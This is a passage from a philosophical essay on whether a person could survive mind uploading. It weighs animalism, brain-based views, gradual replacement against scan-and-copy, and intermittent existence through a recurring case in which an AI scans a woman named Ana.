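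Shoemaker denies that human animals can think. He argues that the causal roles of mental states require whatever has those states to persist through psychological continuity, and that organisms don't persist in that way. Olson replies that the animal in the chair has a healthy brain and a long education, and asks what stops it from using them. If human animals can't think, dogs can't either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that human organisms would then be zombies in the philosophical sense.

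Those who reject the third premise often hold a constitution view. A statue and the lump of clay it is made from share all their matter, but squashing the clay destroys the statue and not the lump, so they seem to be two things in one place. Lynne Rudder Baker and others think a person and an animal are related in the same way. This could support the claim that people survive uploading, since a statue can come to consist of different clay when it gets a new arm. Olson points out that if computers can be conscious, Baker's view allows a computer to constitute a person whom an animal used to constitute.

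The drawback is that two beings are thinking your thoughts. The animal has the same reasons as you to believe that it is the person, and it is wrong, so you can't tell whether you are the one who is mistaken. Harold Noonan answers that "I" refers only to persons, and that only beings who persist through psychological continuity count as persons. When the animal says "I", it is therefore talking about you, and neither of you is mistaken. Olson objects that every person would then occupy the same place as a rational, self-conscious being who isn't a person, and it would be hard to see why being a person mattered. Noonan's proposal is consistent, but it removes the mistake through a rule about words, and two beings are still thinking your thoughts.

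### What keeps an animal going

A human embryo has no psychology, and a patient in a permanent vegetative state has lost hers, but both are living human organisms. So something other than psychology must keep an organism in existence. In *Brain Death*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan accepts the orthodox account of life, which says that an organism is alive while its parts work together under internal regulation to keep its condition stable. He doubts that this requires a brain. Doctors have kept the bodies of brain-dead pregnant women functioning on respirators until the babies could be born. Those bodies continued to fight infection and redirected blood to the uterus, and McMahan finds it hard to believe that they were dead.

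On this account, an animal continues as long as its life does, and a scan doesn't continue anyone's life. The scan may leave the organism unharmed, damage it or scatter its atoms, but in each case, as Olson says, the organism stays behind. The computer running Ana's file was never an embryo of a few dozen cells. A more detailed scan would describe the animal more accurately, but it still wouldn't transfer the animal to the computer.

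This is an instance of Olson's rule that no material thing can be sent as information. He derives the rule from a requirement of immanent causation, which says that a thing's own earlier states must help cause its later ones. The rule is convincing for stones and dogs, but someone who thinks people differ from stones in this respect will want an argument for applying it to people.

Olson considers Lewis's view, that people are made up of temporal parts, the best hope for someone who thinks a person could survive being scanned and later simulated. If any collection of temporal parts makes up an object, there is a material thing that consists of Ana until the scan and a computer 300 years later. But there is also a thing that consists of Ana until midnight and you from then on. If Ana were going to be shot at dawn, she would take no comfort from knowing that this thing would survive. So the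 existence of an object that ends up in a computer doesn't show that a person ends up there.

### The cerebrum transplant

The best-known objection to animalism concerns the cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, on which memory and thought mainly depend. Suppose surgeons move Ana's cerebrum into the skull of Bea, whose own cerebrum has been removed, and leave Ana's brainstem in place so that her body goes on breathing. A woman wakes up with Bea's face and Ana's memories. Most people would say that she is Ana. But a detached cerebrum, like a detached liver, is not an organism, so no animal has moved. Animalism therefore implies that the woman who wakes up is Bea, with a new organ and many false beliefs about her past, and that Ana is still alive but unconscious.

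Olson accepts that this sounds wrong and tries to explain why it does. He argues that in real life, being mentally continuous with someone is conclusive evidence of being that person, so people easily mistake the evidence for what identity consists in. Parfit found this reply weak because someone who thought that personal identity depends on fingerprints could also say that brains seem more important only because, in nearly every actual case, the same brain comes with the same fingerprints.

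A better reply is that the objection relies on the principle that anyone psychologically continuous with Ana must be Ana, and fission shows that this principle has exceptions. But fission doesn't show that a single transplant is one of them, and the ordinary judgement about that case is still evidence against animalism.

Some animalists try to accept the ordinary judgement. New animalists say that the surgeons cut the organism down to a brain, carry it across the room and give it new parts. Hermida (2023) argues from neuroscience, in *Thought experiments, sentience, and animalism*, that such operations wouldn't actually separate the person from the animal. Madden discusses in *Personal Identity and the Self* whether psychology might matter to an organism's persistence. Francescotti (2021) proposes a hybrid account on which people are animals, but go with a transplanted cerebrum and can survive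 the gradual replacement of organic parts with inorganic ones. If any of these proposals works, animalism avoids its strangest consequence. Even then, Ana wouldn't survive in the computer in Case A, because her cerebrum doesn't go there.

### Going where the brain goes

McMahan accepts the ordinary judgement about transplants. He thinks each of us is a conscious subject, or embodied mind, and not an organism. Such a subject exists as long as enough of the same brain keeps its capacity for consciousness. Ana therefore wakes up in Bea's body. The animal she leaves behind is still alive, so McMahan distinguishes two deaths. The subject dies when the capacity for consciousness is irreversibly lost, and the organism dies when its parts irreversibly stop working together.

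Some families already talk this way. Parfit cites Nancy Cruzan, an American woman whose body survived for seven years in a vegetative state. Her gravestone records that she departed in January 1983 and was at peace in December 1990. Olson can point to other families, who conclude that a patient's life has lost its value but still believe she is the one in the hospital bed. Ordinary opinion doesn't favour either view.

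A brain is a material thing, just as an animal is, and scanning doesn't turn it into data. Frances Kamm (2007), reviewing McMahan's book *The Ethics of Killing*, explains that McMahan denies that a person survives teletransportation, because the mind at the far end would have an entirely new physical basis. By the same reasoning, a destructive scan is fatal. But another review of the book reports that McMahan admits this physical requirement is not very well established.

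### A brain without a body

The neurosurgeon Robert White kept the brains of dogs and monkeys alive outside their bodies. Suppose the AI does this to Ana, and her brain goes on thinking in a vat. McMahan can say that Ana is in the vat. The case is much harder for animalists, as Mark Johnston pointed out and Olson (2016) largely concedes in *The remnant-person problem*.

If Ana is an animal, she is the brainless body, and someone else is thinking in the vat. If that person existed before the operation, two people were inside Ana's skin. If not, the surgeons created a person simply by cutting away the tissue that kept her brain alive. Giving that person a body by putting the brain into a new head would then apparently destroy her.

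Olson considers the available solutions. Madden has suggested that the thoughts in the vat belong to the brainless body in another room. But after enough time in the vat, the thoughts would be mostly about the brain's own surroundings, and on Madden's account they would then belong to the brain. Peter van Inwagen holds that particles make up a larger object only when their activity constitutes a life. On that view there would be no detached brain, only particles arranged like one, and so nobody in the vat. Olson calls the proposals "a bit wild" and wishes he had a better one. He adds that constitution views have the same problem, because they must explain why a brain constitutes a person in a vat but not in a head. That objection is fair against Baker, but it doesn't apply to McMahan, who thinks the subject in the vat existed all along.

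### Parfit's late reply

In 2012 Parfit used this difficulty to argue that we are not human beings, if "human beings" means human animals. He thought each of us is the conscious, thinking and controlling part of a human animal. An animal sneezes by having a nose that sneezes, and we don't count two sneezers. Similarly, the animal in your chair thinks only by having a part that thinks, and you are that part. The second premise of Olson's argument is therefore true only in a derivative sense.

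Parfit also had an answer to how you could know which thinker you are. He introduced "Inner-I" for whatever is directly thinking the thought in which the term occurs, and "Outer-I" for the animal. Anyone who thinks "Inner-I am the person" is right. The animal can't be independently mistaken about this, because it makes mistakes only by having a part that makes them.

Olson grants that Parfit's view would solve the problems about transplants, vats and surplus thinkers, and that being a few inches tall would be a minor drawback by comparison. But he objects that Parfit never says why the thinker must be smaller than the animal. If the reason is that feet play no direct part in thinking, the same rule would also divide the thinking organ. The neurons used to imagine faces are not exactly those used to recall names, so one thing would imagine and another would recall. Nothing would do both, though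 a person is supposed to. Parfit needs a rule that excludes feet but includes the whole thinking organ, and although one may exist, he didn't supply it.

Olson's other objection is that brains can outlast minds. If Ana is her brain, she could exist in a jar of formaldehyde with no psychology, which Parfit would never have accepted. If she is instead a "functioning brain" that ceases to exist when thought becomes impossible, there seem to be two brain-sized objects in her skull, and it is unclear why only one of them thinks. The choice would affect when Ana died if the AI scanned people the way laboratories now map brains, by fixing the tissue chemically and then slicing it. She would survive until the slicing if she is her brain, but would already be gone by then if she is a functioning brain.

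Parfit said in the same lecture that a Replica made by a teletransporter would not be him, because it would not have his brain. This is a firmer conclusion than his own formula supports. He also said it wouldn't matter that the Replica was not him.

### Ana rebuilt in flesh

So far Ana's successor has been a computer, and readers may suspect that biological views rest only on a dislike of silicon. To test this, suppose the AI scans Ana's whole body, destroys it, and 300 years later uses the file to build a living woman, cell by cell, out of new matter. This woman gets hungry and catches colds, and Seth's and Block's doubts about conscious computers don't apply to her.

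She is still not Ana on either biological view. An animalist would say that she is a human animal a few minutes old, and McMahan would say that she has a new brain and is therefore a new subject. Both would object to the copying, whatever the copy is made of. Better hardware, or living tissue instead, would address the worries about consciousness but not this objection.

Survival might depend on whether the original atoms are reused. McMahan imagines a bomb annihilating someone and God then putting the same atoms back as they were. He finds it implausible that the result would be a new person. If he took a watch apart, posted the pieces around the world and reassembled them on their return, he would have the same watch. An AI that had kept Ana's atoms and used the scan as an assembly plan might therefore bring her back, though one that used fresh atoms would not. It is odd for her survival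 to depend on this, since her body replaced its atoms throughout her life.

The two biological views disagree about cases in which only the brain is replaced. Suppose the scanner destroys Ana's brain while machines keep the rest of her body alive, and surgeons then give her a new brain grown from her own stem cells and wired according to the file. For an animalist like Olson, Ana has survived with a replacement organ and happens to have very accurate beliefs about her past. For McMahan she is dead, because he thinks a person can survive the replacement of her brain cells only if a small fraction is replaced at a time. An example from Kamm suggests that this limit is too strict. She imagines a virus that destroys three-quarters of someone's brain cells, and a brain that naturally grows replacements. On McMahan's account, the patient might have survived with the remaining quarter, mildly demented,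 but the regrowth would end her existence. Kamm suggests that survival may depend on whether the new cells come from the person's own body or from unrelated matter. This would support the claim that Ana survives with the stem-cell brain, but not that she would survive as a woman built entirely from the file.

### Cases A to E

In Case A, Ana died when she was scanned. A strict animalist would say that if machines kept her brainless body breathing, she died only when they stopped. The upload that asks about her sister 300 years later is someone else, however faithful the emulation.

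On the biological view, the second upload in Case C makes no difference to Ana's survival, because neither upload could have been Ana. A machine in Lima can't affect who is in Oslo, which is an advantage over the no-branching condition. The edits in Case D may make the upload happier or sadder, but they don't affect whether Ana survives. In Case E, Ana is dead and the file is a record of her.

Case B is the exception, since Ana walked away from the scanner and the AI killed her a week later. On a biological view, she was still Ana during that week, the scan had done her no harm, and running the file would not save her.

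It doesn't follow that she should be indifferent to the upload. Olson asks in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022) whether uploading might be just as good for us even if it can't move us to a computer, and an animalist can answer yes. Parfit even wished that animalism were true. He thought that if Bea were the one who woke up with Ana's cerebrum and all her memories, people would more easily see that concern for the future needn't follow identity.

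Olson leans the other way. He imagines kidnappers who scan him harmlessly, run the file, and let him choose whether they torture the upload or the man with his body. Thinking only of himself, he would have them torture the upload without hesitation, and he suspects he wouldn't care about its welfare at all. He says he is not very confident about this. In his example, as in Case B during Ana's last week, the original is also still alive and needs protecting. In Case A, no living original competes with the upload for Ana's concern, and an animalist who thinks she died in the scanner could still think she had reason to hope the upload would be treated well.

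## Copying from a scan compared with gradual replacement

On biological views, the upload is someone else because scanning leaves Ana's brain behind. Gradual uploading seems to avoid this objection. If devices replace her neurons one at a time while she is awake, the brain she has in the evening is arguably the one she had in the morning, with some new parts. Many people who think a scanner would kill them also think they could survive this. If they are right about gradual replacement, either survival depends on how a person moves from brain to computer, or they are wrong that scanning would kill them.

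### Speeding up the replacement

Chalmers argues for the second possibility by imagining that surgeons replace 1% of the brain of a man called Dave each month with silicon circuits that do the same job, until none of the original is left after 100 months.

1. After each replacement, the patient is the same person as before it.
2. If so, the patient with the silicon brain is Dave, because identity is transitive.
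3. Therefore the patient with the silicon brain is Dave.

Someone who rejects the first premise has to say that one of the replacements ended Dave's life. But the surgeons could divide that replacement into smaller ones, down to single neurons, and it is hard to believe that losing one neuron kills anybody. Another option is that Dave survives each step to a slightly smaller degree and so dies gradually. Chalmers replies that the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains might then be killing us gradually too.

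He then speeds up the procedure. If Dave can survive it over years, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. The limit is instant uploading, in which the whole brain changes at once:

1. Dave survives gradual uploading.
2. If he survives gradual uploading, he survives instant uploading.
3. Therefore he survives instant uploading.

Chalmers is reasonably confident of the first premise, especially if Dave is conscious throughout, because he finds an unbroken stream of consciousness a very strong reason to think the same person continues. But he admits that a very fast procedure would replace large parts of the brain from one moment to the next, making an unbroken stream less certain. Wiley, writing for Carboncopies, an organisation Koene founded to promote brain emulation, doubts that an unbroken stream matters. He points out that we treat patients as the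 same people after medical episodes that should have interrupted their stream of consciousness.

Chalmers thinks a pessimist should attack the second premise by arguing that the intermediate stages matter. In the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, most people say that a ship is still the same ship after sailors replace its planks one by one over the years, but that an exact duplicate built from new timber is a new ship. Chalmers isn't sure how much this shows about people, since the question about the ship may only be about how to use a word.

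### Distance and speed

Even if Dave survives instant uploading, Ana's situation is different, because a scanner destroyed her brain and her file may run on another continent. Wiley and Koene (2016) nevertheless argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy must either both preserve the person or both fail to.

To make the comparison fair, the thought experiment assumes that both procedures produce artificial brains that are identical down to the last atom. In scan-and-copy, engineers build the brain from the scan. In instant replacement, billions of tiny devices move into place beside the neurons, learn their functions, and take over all at once when someone flips a switch.

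Instant replacement, like scan-and-copy, makes the work of Dave's neurons jump from one place to another, although it appears to leave him where he is. A device can't occupy exactly the same place as the neuron it replaces, and the centres of the two are perhaps 10 to 100 microns apart. In scan-and-copy, the jump may be across a room or to another star. If distance mattered, there would have to be either a sharp limit, so that Dave survived a jump of 93 centimetres but not one of 94, or a range of distances over which the result was partly Dave and partly somebody new. Wiley and Koene find both absurd, since the resulting brains would be exactly alike. They also find it suspicious that people feel safe with distances too small for them to see, and wonder whether much larger or smaller aliens would draw the line elsewhere.

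They also say that the tiny jumps in a whole brain add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. This proves little, because no single part moves that far, just as nobody travels hundreds of kilometres when a million people each take one step.

The same reasoning applies to speed. Replacing a human brain takes about 1,000 days at 1,000 neurons a second, 100 days at 10,000 a second, and one day at a million a second. If Dave survives the slow procedure but not the instant one, there must again be either a sharp speed limit or a range of speeds at which he partly survives. Wiley and Koene conclude that a theory in which neither speed nor distance matters is simpler, and that nobody could ever detect the extra fact that the other theory requires.

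### Pessimism about both routes

Wiley and Koene are optimistic about surviving uploading, but they recognise that the equivalence they claim between copying from a scan and gradual replacement doesn't prove that anyone survives either. Someone who thinks a person doesn't survive being copied from a scan could use the same equivalence to reject gradual replacement too.

Labukt (2025), in *A Philosophical Metabolism Problem*, argues that if you should have no special concern for a replica of yourself, and the speed and size of the replacements make no difference, then ordinary metabolism also undermines your self-interested reasons to care about your future. Labukt cites a study of human brain tissue which implies that half the brain's proteins turn over in about 20 days. On these premises, you would have almost no self-interested reason to care what happens to you in ten years. Labukt leaves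 open whether you would still exist then, and thinks we should take the conclusion seriously. Most people will see it as a reason to reject one of the premises.

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider are pessimistic about both routes for a different reason. In a passage that Wiley and Koene quote, they object that in instant uploading a person would have to move from brain to computer without passing through the space between. Chalmers answers that a university can move to another town by decree, and a database to another machine, without crossing the space between. These examples show that some things can move discontinuously, but not that a brain or an animal can.

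Corabi and Schneider think that gradual uploading has the same problem. According to Goldwater, they say there is a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and the new mind begins, however long the process takes. Chalmers replies that they have misunderstood the procedure, because a working brain exists throughout and simply becomes less biological.

They also argue that if gradual uploading preserves a stream of consciousness, it could do so in two places at once. Chalmers doubts this, because each new device has to work with the rest of the brain. A second set of devices that only recorded the brain's activity would be a backup, not part of Dave's brain. If two sets did share the work and later separated, Dave would have undergone fission, which is already a problem for people with ordinary brains.

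Chalmers has the stronger argument in this exchange. Corabi and Schneider's objections are strong against a procedure that sends data to a computer, but much weaker against one that repairs a working brain with unusual parts.

### Immanent causation

In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (2025), Clas Weber argues that people could survive gradual replacement but not instant replacement or scan-and-copy. Wiley and Koene call this view a fallacy.

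He begins with ordinary objects. A tree that grows new leaves every spring is still the same tree, and a car that comes back from the garage with new brakes is still the same car. If something destroyed all the tree's cells and replaced them at once, there would be a new tree. If the mechanics threw away every part of the car overnight and assembled the same model from new parts, its owner would have a new car. Wiley and Koene's argument about speed is quite general, so it implies that these judgements are mistaken too.

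Weber says the speed of replacement matters only as a sign of the degree of immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier state helps cause its later state. A rock, for instance, is round today largely because it was round yesterday. When one thing affects another, as when a sculptor carves a block of marble, philosophers call the causation transeunt. Olson also thinks material things need immanent causation to persist.

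Suppose one of Michelangelo's statues has crumbled to dust over the centuries, and somebody collects every grain and puts it back exactly where it was. Weber thinks this would produce a replica, because the new statue gets its shape from the restorer's work, not from the old statue having kept its shape until then.

McMahan thought a watch that was taken apart and reassembled would still be the same watch. This seems to be a counterexample, but the watch's gears and springs keep their shapes while they are apart and so preserve much of its structure, whereas grains of marble preserve almost none of the statue's. Ana's upload has a weaker claim to be the original than either the watch or the statue, since it contains none of her original parts.

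The scan creates a causal link between Ana and the upload, which is stubborn because she was. The link runs from her brain through a scanner and a file to a computer that somebody else built. A defender of the wide psychological criterion can accept this as a reliable cause, but Weber argues that it is not immanent, because it passes through things outside Ana.

### A worked example

Gradual replacement eventually removes every original part, but Weber argues that it still involves more immanent causation than instant replacement. Once a new part has worked with the others for a while, it belongs to the object and can help the object absorb the next one.

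He illustrates this with an object made of 100 identical parts, each of which contributes equally to what the object does next. A replacement counts as new for three units of time and as old after that. The degree of immanent causation is the share of parts that are old. If one part changes per unit of time, ten have changed after ten units. Seven of those have been there long enough to count as old, so three parts are new and 97 are old. Faster replacement leaves more new parts:

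| Parts replaced per unit of time | Parts still new after ten units | Degree of immanent causation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 97% |
| 5 | 15 | 85% |
| 10 | 30 | 70% |

If all 100 parts change at once, every part is new and the degree is zero.

The same rule gives a rough idea of how fast Dave's surgeons could work. Nobody knows how long an artificial neuron would take to become an established part of the brain, but suppose it takes an hour and the brain has 86 billion neurons. If the surgeons replace 1,000 neurons a second, only 3.6 million are new at any time, and the degree of immanent causation stays above 99.99%. If they replace a million a second, 3.6 billion are new and the degree is about 96%. If they replace the whole brain within an hour, every part is still new when they finish, and the degree is zero.

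The result depends heavily on how long a part takes to stop being new, and people who favour gradual replacement disagree about whether time matters. Labukt reports that Unger sees no threat to self-interest in replacing all of someone's matter in a tenth of a second, if the pieces are small enough. McMahan thinks speed also matters, and suggests that replacing 1% twice a day for 50 days might already leave no definite answer about whether the patient should have any special concern for the resulting person. Weber requires small steps and adds that a part probably needs some time to settle in, so Unger's procedure would be too fast on his model.

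### From trees to people

Weber still has to show that people are like trees and cars in this respect. He argues that gradual replacement leaves one brain, which slowly turns from biological to artificial, whereas instant replacement and scan-and-copy each involve two brains and destroy one of them. If a person survives only as long as the hardware that supports her mental life, she can survive gradual replacement but not the other two procedures.

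This is the narrow version of the psychological criterion, with an artificial brain allowed as a continuation of the original. Weber thinks it has a good claim to be the standard view. But somebody who accepts the wide version can agree with everything he says about trees, statues and brains and still believe that Ana survives as her upload. His argument gives people who already think they need their brains a good reason to distinguish gradual replacement from copying, but it gives others much less reason to think they need their brains.

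Wiley and Koene would reject the comparison with trees because they hold the abstract view of minds. On that view, immanent causation between one brain and the next is no more necessary than it is between two printings of *Hamlet*. Their disagreement with Weber is therefore mostly about whether a person is a material thing. Goldwater objected that gradual replacement isn't uploading, which Weber regards as a dispute about words. But Weber does identify a difference between copying from a scan and gradual replacement that could affect survival if people are material things, which Goldwater's objection did not.

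### How small differences add up

Weber also questions the form of Wiley and Koene's argument. They compare gradual replacement with instant replacement, and instant replacement with scan-and-copy, and conclude that the first and last don't differ in any way that matters. But small, irrelevant differences can add up to a relevant one. Conscious Entities' *Downloading Hauskeller* (2013), a blog post, imagines somebody altering a portrait so slowly that nobody notices, until it has become a picture of someone else. No single brushstroke made it a picture of a different person. (The example doesn't show that Dave becomes someone else, because the portrait loses its likeness while Dave's brain keeps working as before.)

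Wiley and Koene anticipate a version of this objection. They reply that everyone agrees a heap of sand differs from a single grain, so the only puzzle is where the change happens, whereas with uploading people disagree about whether the two ends differ at all. This is a fair reply to someone who relies only on the heap argument, but Weber also uses the examples of trees and cars, which give him an independent reason to think that the ends differ.

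He then has to accept either a sharp limit or a range of cases with no definite answer about whether the patient survived. He thinks we already have to accept this for trees. Identity might be fully preserved above some threshold of immanent causation and unclear below it, and the threshold itself might be vague. It is much harder to believe that one's own survival could be indefinite. Weber suggests that this is because we imagine our future from the inside, and nobody can imagine being a borderline case of having an experience. This difficulty doesn't show that indefinite survival is impossible.

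Weber says that he would choose gradual uploading over scanning, and that this preference isn't irrational. He doesn't claim to have proved that gradual uploading is safe or that scanning is fatal, and his more modest conclusion is well supported.

### Ana's route

Ana's forced scan was scan-and-copy, and no part of the computer that runs her file ever worked as part of her brain. Someone who thinks a person can survive uploading only through gradual replacement must therefore say that Ana died in the scanner in Case A, however good the scan was, and that neither upload in Case C is her. In Case B she died a week after the scan, when the AI killed her.

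Someone who accepts Wiley and Koene's equivalence and thinks a person can survive gradual replacement should say that Ana can survive the scan. If her file runs as software on an ordinary computer, they would also need to accept that a simulation is enough for survival, because the argument compares procedures that both end with the same artificial brain. Wiley and Koene think a simulation should be enough, but a reader could accept their argument about speed and distance without accepting that.

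An AI that wanted to keep people alive on Weber's terms could replace their neurons gradually while they were conscious. At a million neurons a second, this would take about a day per person. The AI would then have to keep each artificial brain rather than store the person as a file, because a file copied from Ana's artificial brain would be no more closely connected to her than one copied from her biological brain.

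## A long gap between the scan and the first run

In Case A, the emulation starts 300 years after Ana's brain is destroyed. Until then, nobody has her thoughts and nothing performs her brain's functions. If the upload is Ana, where was she during those years?

One answer is that Ana was in the archive between the scan and the first run. On the abstract version of the pattern view, she exists wherever something carries her pattern. The file carries it, so she exists throughout that long period, though she does and feels nothing.

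Another answer is that she stopped existing at the scan and came back when the machine started. People should give this answer if they accept the wide version of the psychological criterion but think a person has to be more than a recording. The closest-continuer theory can allow it too, since the upload in Case A has no rival.

The remaining answer is that Ana ceased to exist in the scanner and a new person came into existence 300 years later. Animalism, McMahan's view and the narrow version of the psychological criterion all imply this.

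Ana's return sounds less strange on Lewis's view that people are spread out in time and made up of temporal parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Parts* calls perdurance. Her life could have a missing stretch, just as Indonesia is one country with sea between its islands. Dean Zimmerman (1999), in *The Compatibility of Materialism and Survival*, grants that believers in temporal parts can account for survival after death more easily. They still have to explain why the part that begins 300 years later belongs to Ana and not to somebody else.

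### Two beginnings

The classic argument against coming back uses a principle from Locke, who wrote that "one thing cannot have two beginnings of existence":

1. Nothing can have two beginnings of existence.
2. If Ana stopped existing at the scan and existed again 300 years later, she would have two beginnings.
3. Therefore Ana did not stop existing and then exist again.

Zimmerman thinks the principle is trivially true if a beginning is the first moment at which something exists, because nothing can have two first moments. But then the second premise is false, because Ana's first moment came decades before the scan. If a beginning is instead any change from not existing to existing, the second premise is true, but Zimmerman thinks the principle is far from obvious. It then amounts to the claim that gaps are impossible, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

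Locke's stated reason, that one thing can't be in different places at the same instant, doesn't help either. It would stop Ana from being both uploads in Case C, but someone who lives, stops and lives again 300 years later is never in two places at once. In *How to Live Forever without Saving your Soul*, Trenton Merricks (2001) doubts that Locke wanted to rule out gaps, since Locke's psychological account of persons seems to permit them. Merricks cites Harold Noonan's suggestion that Locke adopted the account partly so that people could live after death even if they had no immaterial souls.

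Merricks uses an everyday example in which something seems to come back after it has stopped existing. A jeweller takes a watch apart to clean it. Suppose that the watch then stops existing. When the jeweller puts it back together, its owner gets the same watch, even though it didn't exist in between. Merricks claims only that this description makes sense, and he acknowledges that some people would say the watch existed all along, in pieces. Olson (2015), in *Life After Death and the Devastation of the Grave*, adds that a watchmaker could tell from the heap of pieces exactly what sort of watch it was. If somebody had melted the watch down, hardly anyone would think that putting its atoms back would restore it.

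Ana's brain is more like the melted watch. The file describes the brain in great detail but isn't a piece of it. Olson notes that a teletransporter's operators could post their data instead of sending it by radio, and nobody would say that the envelope contained the traveller's remains.

The other example is a meeting that starts at nine, breaks for lunch and resumes at two. Nobody counts this as two meetings or worries about where the meeting was during lunch. An opponent of gaps will reply that a meeting can be interrupted because it is an event, and events consist of stages, but that people are different. If a woman at the meeting vanished at noon and someone just like her appeared at two, her colleagues would want to know whether it was really her. Someone who believes in temporal parts can resist this reply, because on that view people consist of stages too.

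But a meeting needs more than written minutes to continue. The same people also come back to the same unfinished business. If strangers found the minutes 300 years later and took up item four, this would hardly count as the same meeting. The example therefore gives better support to the claim that something can survive a gap than to the claim that Ana survives this one.

### Resurrection without a soul

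Christian philosophers who think people are wholly material have studied such gaps much more closely than writers on uploading have, because they believe the dead will live again long after their bodies have rotted.

Peter van Inwagen posed the problem in 1978 with a story about monks who claim to have a manuscript in St Augustine's handwriting. They admit it burned in 457, but say God recreated it in 458. Van Inwagen thinks not even an omnipotent being could do this. God could make a perfect copy, but Augustine wouldn't have written it.

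He says the same about people. A living body's own processes put its atoms where they are. If God reassembled a man after his cremation, God would have put the atoms in place, and the result would be a new man. Ana's upload has less in common with her than the reassembled man has with the dead one, because it doesn't contain her atoms.

However, an AI that saved Ana's atoms and used the scan as a plan for reassembling them might still not bring her back. Merricks reports that for centuries most Christian thinkers understood resurrection as reassembly, and that critics asked what God would do about cannibals, whose bodies include atoms from the people they have eaten. He adds that if someone reassembled the atoms he had when he was five, the result obviously wouldn't be him. It is hard to see why reassembling the atoms from his last day would be any different.

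Van Inwagen's own solution was that God might secretly remove each corpse, or at least its brain, and leave a fake to decay. Zimmerman found this as unsatisfying as the idea that God planted dinosaur bones to test people's faith. He instead proposed the "falling elevator" model, named after cartoon characters who survive by jumping out of an elevator just before it hits the ground.

In this model, God acts on Ana's body just before she dies and gives each of its particles the power to produce two later ones. One is the same particle continuing in place as part of her corpse. The other appears in the next world, or in the distant future, in the same position relative to its neighbours. The new particles form a living body whose structure comes directly from the dying one. Because the corpse isn't alive, it isn't a rival candidate for being Ana, and she continues as the living body.

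Zimmerman argues that a cause can act across a gap in time, with nothing in between. But he requires that nothing present at any time during the gap be enough by itself to produce the later body. Otherwise the causal chain could pass through a transporter's circuits or a blueprint in God's mind, and van Inwagen would rightly call the result a replica.

This condition counts strongly against Ana's survival, because her file is just such a blueprint. Throughout the 300 years, the file and a suitable machine would be enough to produce the upload. On Zimmerman's model, she could jump across three empty centuries, but not by means of a recording. Zimmerman even allows that God could do without special particles by commanding that there be a body just like the one Zimmerman had at death, much as Frederick the Great might send for the tallest man in the kingdom without knowing who that was. The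 new body's details would then depend directly on the old body and not on any record. An AI can't give such a command, so it can't make the upload without the file.

The model also conflicts with Williams's principle that whether X is Y should depend only on X and Y, because Ana's survival depends on her corpse being dead. Zimmerman, who believes in souls, finds theories that violate this principle implausible but argues that van Inwagen's materialism leads to one. William Hasker reviewed later defences of the model in *Materialism and the Resurrection* and concluded that its prospects "are not bright".

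In *The Metaphysical Problem of Intermittent Existence and the Possibility of Resurrection*, David Hershenov (2003) holds that a human organism could stop existing, perhaps through cremation, and later live again. He argues that some of the supposed obstacles to this are dubious. If he is right, animalists don't have to reject intermittent existence. That might support the claim that the living woman the AI builds from a scan of Ana's whole body is Ana, but it can't support the same claim about the upload, which isn't an organism.

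Merricks goes further and denies that there is any general criterion of personal identity. He concludes that a person could come back after a gap even if nothing explained why the later person was her. This answers the objection that no explanation is available, but it gives Ana little comfort. In Case C, the Oslo upload might be Ana and the Lima upload a stranger, though nothing would explain the difference and no one could find out which was Ana. Merricks says that a materialist's only hope of an afterlife rests on God's promises, whereas Ana can rely only on the AI's intentions.

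A psychological criterion still faces the problem of duplicates, which is much older than stories about teletransporters. Merricks quotes the American theologian Jonathan Edwards, who raised it as a student in the 1720s. Edwards imagined that God annihilated him and then created two beings with his memories, one happy and one in torment, neither aware of the other.

### Streams of consciousness

Some philosophers think that a person lasts as long as her stream of consciousness. When Ana listens to a tune, each note runs into the next within her experience, and on this view such links make her the same person from one moment to the next. Barry Dainton is the view's best-known defender.

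If survival required an unbroken stream of consciousness, a person would die every time she fell into dreamless sleep. Wiley explains that Dainton avoids this conclusion by requiring only the potential for continuous experience, which a sleeping person still has.

A sleeping brain has a capacity for consciousness in the way that a parked car has a capacity to be driven. The file in Case A is more like the plans for a car, which can't be driven even though someone could use them to build one. The file will lead to experience if somebody runs it, but for most of the 300 years the computer that will run it may not exist. On the most natural understanding of a capacity for consciousness, Ana's ended with her brain, and the upload has a new one.

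A defender of uploading could point out that the upload wouldn't notice the gap. If the scan catches Ana halfway through hearing a word, the upload hears the second half with the first half still fresh. But in Case C both uploads have this experience, and they are two people. So the experience can't be enough to make an upload Ana, at least if she can be only one person. The stream theorist needs some further link, and a continuing brain is an obvious candidate.

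### Sleep, anaesthesia and deep cold

Ordinary life includes many gaps in consciousness. Dreamless sleep can last an hour or more at a stretch, and general anaesthesia can last many hours. Neither is very similar to storing a scan, because the brain stays active in both, although anaesthesia suppresses its activity much more than sleep does.

Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest is a closer comparison. To operate on the main artery near the heart, surgeons sometimes cool a patient to about 18°C and stop her circulation completely. Electrodes on her scalp then detect no brain activity. Surgeons usually try to limit this stage to 30 or 40 minutes, because the risk of brain damage rises after that. Then they warm her up, and she normally wakes with her memories and character intact.

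Accidents have produced longer gaps. Wiley describes people who fell into freezing water or snow, were found an hour or more later, and were revived in hospital. Some had cooled to below 14°C. He says that neurons stop working below about 21°C, and concludes that none of the coldest patient's neurons fired for a full hour. He infers this from her temperature, since nobody was recording her brain activity at the time. But even if a few neurons did fire, it is very hard to believe that her survival depended on them.

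Nobody thinks the patients who went home were different people from those who were admitted. Wiley's doubts about the stream of consciousness rest on these cases, which are good evidence against the view that survival requires continuous brain activity. Dainton can reply that the cold brain still had the potential for experience because it needed only warming.

The patients are a much weaker precedent for Case A, in which the original brain and body no longer exist. The patients' activity stopped for a time, but their brains and bodies existed throughout. Each connection between neurons was there at the end of the hour because it had been there at the beginning, which is the kind of immanent causation that Weber and Olson require. The doctors needed no record of anyone's memories, since restoring warmth and circulation was enough for the brain to resume its activity.

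Circulatory arrest is a better precedent for pausing a running emulation than for the gap between Ana's scan and the first run. If someone stops the upload between two steps of its program and restarts it a century later, its situation is quite like the chilled patient's. The gap between Ana's brain and the computer would be more like an operation that no one has ever had, in which surgeons destroy a patient's brain and build another from their notes.

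### One second or 300 years

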